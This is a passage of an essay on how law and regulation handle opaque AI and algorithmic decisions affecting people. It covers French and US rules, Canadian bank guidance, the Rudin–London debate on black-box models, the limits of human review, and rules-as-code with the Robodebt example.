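French law offers something close to a fresh decision on appeal. According to the Conseil constitutionnel, an authority that decides by algorithm alone must allow an administrative appeal, and it can't rely only on the algorithm to decide that appeal. The official may still look at the algorithm's result, so the decision isn't entirely fresh. An office that wanted a fresh decision would hide the result until the official had reached a conclusion.

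The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers US federal agencies' use of AI, and it was still the governing policy in August 2026, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). Its safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. If an agency doesn't follow these practices, it must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

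None of these safeguards requires the agency to explain an individual output. The memorandum encourages agencies to prefer more explainable models where possible, but an agency that can't inspect a model may test it by querying it and observing the outputs. An unexplained refusal can therefore comply with the memorandum if the agency has tested the system and the claimant can ask a person to review the decision.

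Agencies may also avoid the safeguards by having a person review the AI's work. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants usually isn't high-impact. In OPM's view, if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official supplies the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool can significantly affect an outcome and still escape the safeguards.

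OPM's reasoning holds only if the official actually checks the file. An agency can't be sure of that without testing, but testing is one of the safeguards that no longer apply once the agency assumes its reviewers are independent. Some agencies also have trouble classifying their systems. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that an inspector general told the Small Business Administration to classify its high-impact uses better.

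### Annulling the decision

Courts can annul an authority's decision. Since July 2020, French law has voided any fully automated decision issued without a statement that it came from an algorithm. Under *State Farm*, US courts can set aside an agency's decision if the agency can't explain it satisfactorily, although the judge in the NEH case relied on constitutional grounds instead. In passenger cases, the CJEU requires that the court be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the assessment criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake. An authority that can't show the court how its program reached a match could lose for that reason alone.

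Annulling a decision mostly helps people who sue, and it may not settle even their claims, because the authority can decide again and refuse for a reason it can explain. If an authority using an opaque model wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 50 of them go to court, the other 950 may gain nothing unless the court rules against the whole system.

### Accepting the output on its record

Canada's regulator of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), is more permissive. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025) does not prohibit any modelling approach, as OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions.

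Each institution rates the risk of its models, using factors such as a model's complexity, its autonomy and its effect on customers. The rating determines how often and how thoroughly staff review and monitor the model, and how senior its approver must be. Before using AI, the institution should consider how much explainability the purpose requires and whether a "black box" needs other controls. It can also narrow the model's scope, add safeguards, try a different kind of model or set aside capital to cover losses. OSFI added more guidance on explainability after firms asked for it, but institutions still have to work out how explainable a particular model must be.

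OSFI defines model risk as the risk of financial harm from a model, including the cost of a damaged reputation. This makes sense for a regulator that has to keep banks solvent. If an opaque model underestimates mortgage losses, extra capital can absorb them. But that capital does not help an applicant the model wrongly refuses, and the bank loses only the profit it would have made on the loan, which never appears in its accounts.

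### Do high-stakes decisions need opaque models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks explanations of AI-supported decisions rarely show what drove the model's output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants misdescribes it for the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in.

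Rudin also rejects the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful data. COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts reoffending, can draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model of three rules that was about as accurate on data from Florida. The small model predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin suggests that the law could forbid opaque models where an interpretable one performs equally well, or at least require developers to report how well interpretable models perform.

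But the three rules also show a weakness in this argument. Anyone can see why they predict that a 19-year-old man will be arrested again, yet being young and male is a bad reason to keep him in jail. Interpretability makes that reason visible but doesn't justify using it. The approach also doesn't suit every input. Three rules about age and past offences can't assess the transcript of an hour-long hearing, and agencies want language models to read such documents.

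The philosopher Alex John London defended opaque models in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that medicine should treat diagnostic models the same way, testing how well each one works for a specific purpose and restricting it to that purpose. He argues that requiring a model people can understand could harm patients if that model is less accurate.

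A convincing mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers tested two of the drugs against a placebo, in groups of about 750 patients each, 63 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 on the placebo.

That trial worked because it assigned the drugs at random. Developers often test a model on old records instead, and can miss a dangerous mistake. In the 1990s, researchers found that a model had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records, but only because doctors had given the asthma patients intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma, even though its predictions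 would have been accurate on more records of the same kind. The researchers noticed the problem because one of their models consisted of readable rules. London's argument is therefore much stronger when somebody has tested decisions made with the model, not just its predictions.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has published a possible compromise for finance in *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). The paper, which gives the writers' own views and not the bank's, suggests that regulators recognise a trade-off between explainability and performance. Existing rules effectively prohibit the most advanced models if supervisors apply them strictly, according to the Swiss banking-law site cdbf.ch. The paper would instead match the required explainability to the use, so an internal chatbot would need less than a system that directly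 affects customers. A bank could use a poorly explainable model that performed better if it added safeguards. These may include frequent testing and ongoing monitoring, according to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow tighter limits on models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. Regulators could restrict these models to certain risks or set an output floor. Suppose a standard formula requires €100 million, the floor is 70% of that, and the bank's opaque model produces €40 million. The bank would still have to hold €70 million. The regulator can limit the damage from a wrong output without understanding how the model produced it.

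It's harder to protect an applicant this way, because a refusal isn't an amount that a regulator can limit. The bank also gets most of the benefit from a better model, while the lack of an explanation harms the applicant. And the model may be better only for the people the bank accepted. Nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan, so a model that wrongly refused everyone from one town could still have an excellent record on the loans it approved.

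### Rights and safety

London's case is strongest for decisions like those in the Drug A trial, where the company soon finds out whether a participant had the reaction. After a benefit refusal, nothing happens later to show whether the claimant had good cause to leave her job. The office can compare the model's recommendations with those of experienced referees, but the referees are right only if they have applied the law properly to the facts, and somebody has to look at their reasons to check that.

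A claimant who is refused also needs reasons for herself, because she has a right to contest the refusal and a low error rate doesn't help her do that. A trial participant mainly wants to be safe, so a more accurate model may serve her better than one whose outputs can be explained.

Some decisions concern both rights and safety. Passenger screening is meant to protect the public, but the CJEU still insisted on passengers' right to challenge the result. The error rate of screening is also hard to measure. Officials can count the matches that turn out to be false, but they don't investigate everyone the system didn't flag, so they can't tell how many criminals it missed. A safety purpose therefore doesn't justify using an opaque model unless the authority has a way to discover the model's mistakes and the people affected have a way to challenge them.

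### Can human review replace an explanation?

Many of these rules rely on a person at some point. In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, questioned that approach, saying that overseeing individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). They want financial firms to assign responsibility for the whole process, as they would have before AI. Firms had already told the Bank of England that human review was breaking down as AI spread (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*).

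Staff time is part of the problem. If an office makes 100,000 decisions a year and spends 20 minutes reviewing each, the middle of Nevada's estimated range, it needs about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 full-time officials. At one minute each, one official could review them all, and the office could still report that a person had reviewed every decision.

Staff cuts make it tempting to drop human review. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reported in October that Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT security at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer has the resources. Rojas was discussing AI in government generally, not decisions about individuals, and he wanted strict limits on what AI agents could do. But a benefit office that loses staff will face the same pressure.

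Even with enough staff, review may not help. In the experiment with food-assistance caseworkers, wrong suggestions made them less accurate than they were on their own. An official who receives an output without an explanation can either accept it, which adds no protection, or work through the file from the beginning, which saves no time compared with not using the model.

Making someone responsible for the whole process can be cheaper and may reveal more. An office could have referees decide 2,000 randomly chosen files a year without seeing the model's recommendations. If they disagreed with the model on 100, the overall disagreement rate would be about 5%, give or take a percentage point. The office could also look for patterns that no single file would show, as the drug company did when it compared risk ratings across its sites.

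But at that rate, referees would also disagree with the model on about 4,900 of the other 98,000 files, which nobody would have checked. A bank might accept that, but a benefit office shouldn't, because some of those files will belong to people who were wrongly refused benefits. The office should take the random sample and also give a fresh decision to anyone who asks.

### Letting fixed rules decide

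An office can avoid many unexplained outputs by having lawyers and programmers write the legal conditions as code, and using that code instead of a model to decide each case. The explanation then comes from the same computation as the decision.

Suppose a heating grant has three conditions, and an applicant meets only one of them:

| Condition | Her application | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income of no more than €20,000 | €21,500 | Fails by €1,500 |
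| Address in the region | In the region | Passes |
| Application by 30 November | 3 December | Fails by three days |

The program refuses the grant and records both failures. It then reruns the application with facts changed, alone and in combination, and finds that she would qualify only if both her income and the date were different. This takes very little computing, since even ten yes-or-no facts give only 1,023 combinations of changes to try. The letter can tell her that correcting her income won't be enough, and that if she has a receipt showing she applied on 28 November, she needs to send that as well.

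A language model could turn the record into a readable letter, and software could check that the letter includes every failed condition, figure and date. The models in Arunkumar V's study performed best when the work was divided this way. The design also fits the French ruling, because the authority defines the rules in advance and can explain exactly how it applied them.

However, the code may misstate the law. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded benefits back if the average didn't match what they had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits with no earnings. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. The calculation was easy to explain but wrong, and in 2019 the government conceded in court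 that a debt based on it was invalid. The American memorandum's safeguards wouldn't apply to such a scheme, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. An agency that replaced an opaque model with fixed rules should still have to test the system, but the memorandum would no longer require it.

The program also needs facts as input. If a language model reads the applicant's payslips and reports an income of €21,500, the office still depends on an output it may be unable to explain. But the letter can state the figure and identify the payslips it came from, so the applicant can easily check whether it is wrong.

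This doesn't work when the "fact" is itself a judgement. A program can apply the rule that a worker who left her job without good cause gets no benefits. But first someone has to decide whether, say, a manager's repeated insults were good cause, and that may be the whole dispute. Fixed rules also can't settle which of two witnesses to believe or what is best for a child. Legislators could replace some of these standards with precise ones, for example by treating any job more than 50 kilometres away as unsuitable. Such a rule would make the decision easy to explain, but it would treat a claimant with a car the same as one who can't drive.

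A statute cannot determine whether a participant in the Drug A trial will have a dangerous reaction, or how much scarring a liver biopsy contains. A company could use a fixed formula to predict the reaction and explain exactly how it calculated each patient's score, but it would still have to test the formula on real patients to find out how well the scores predict the reaction.
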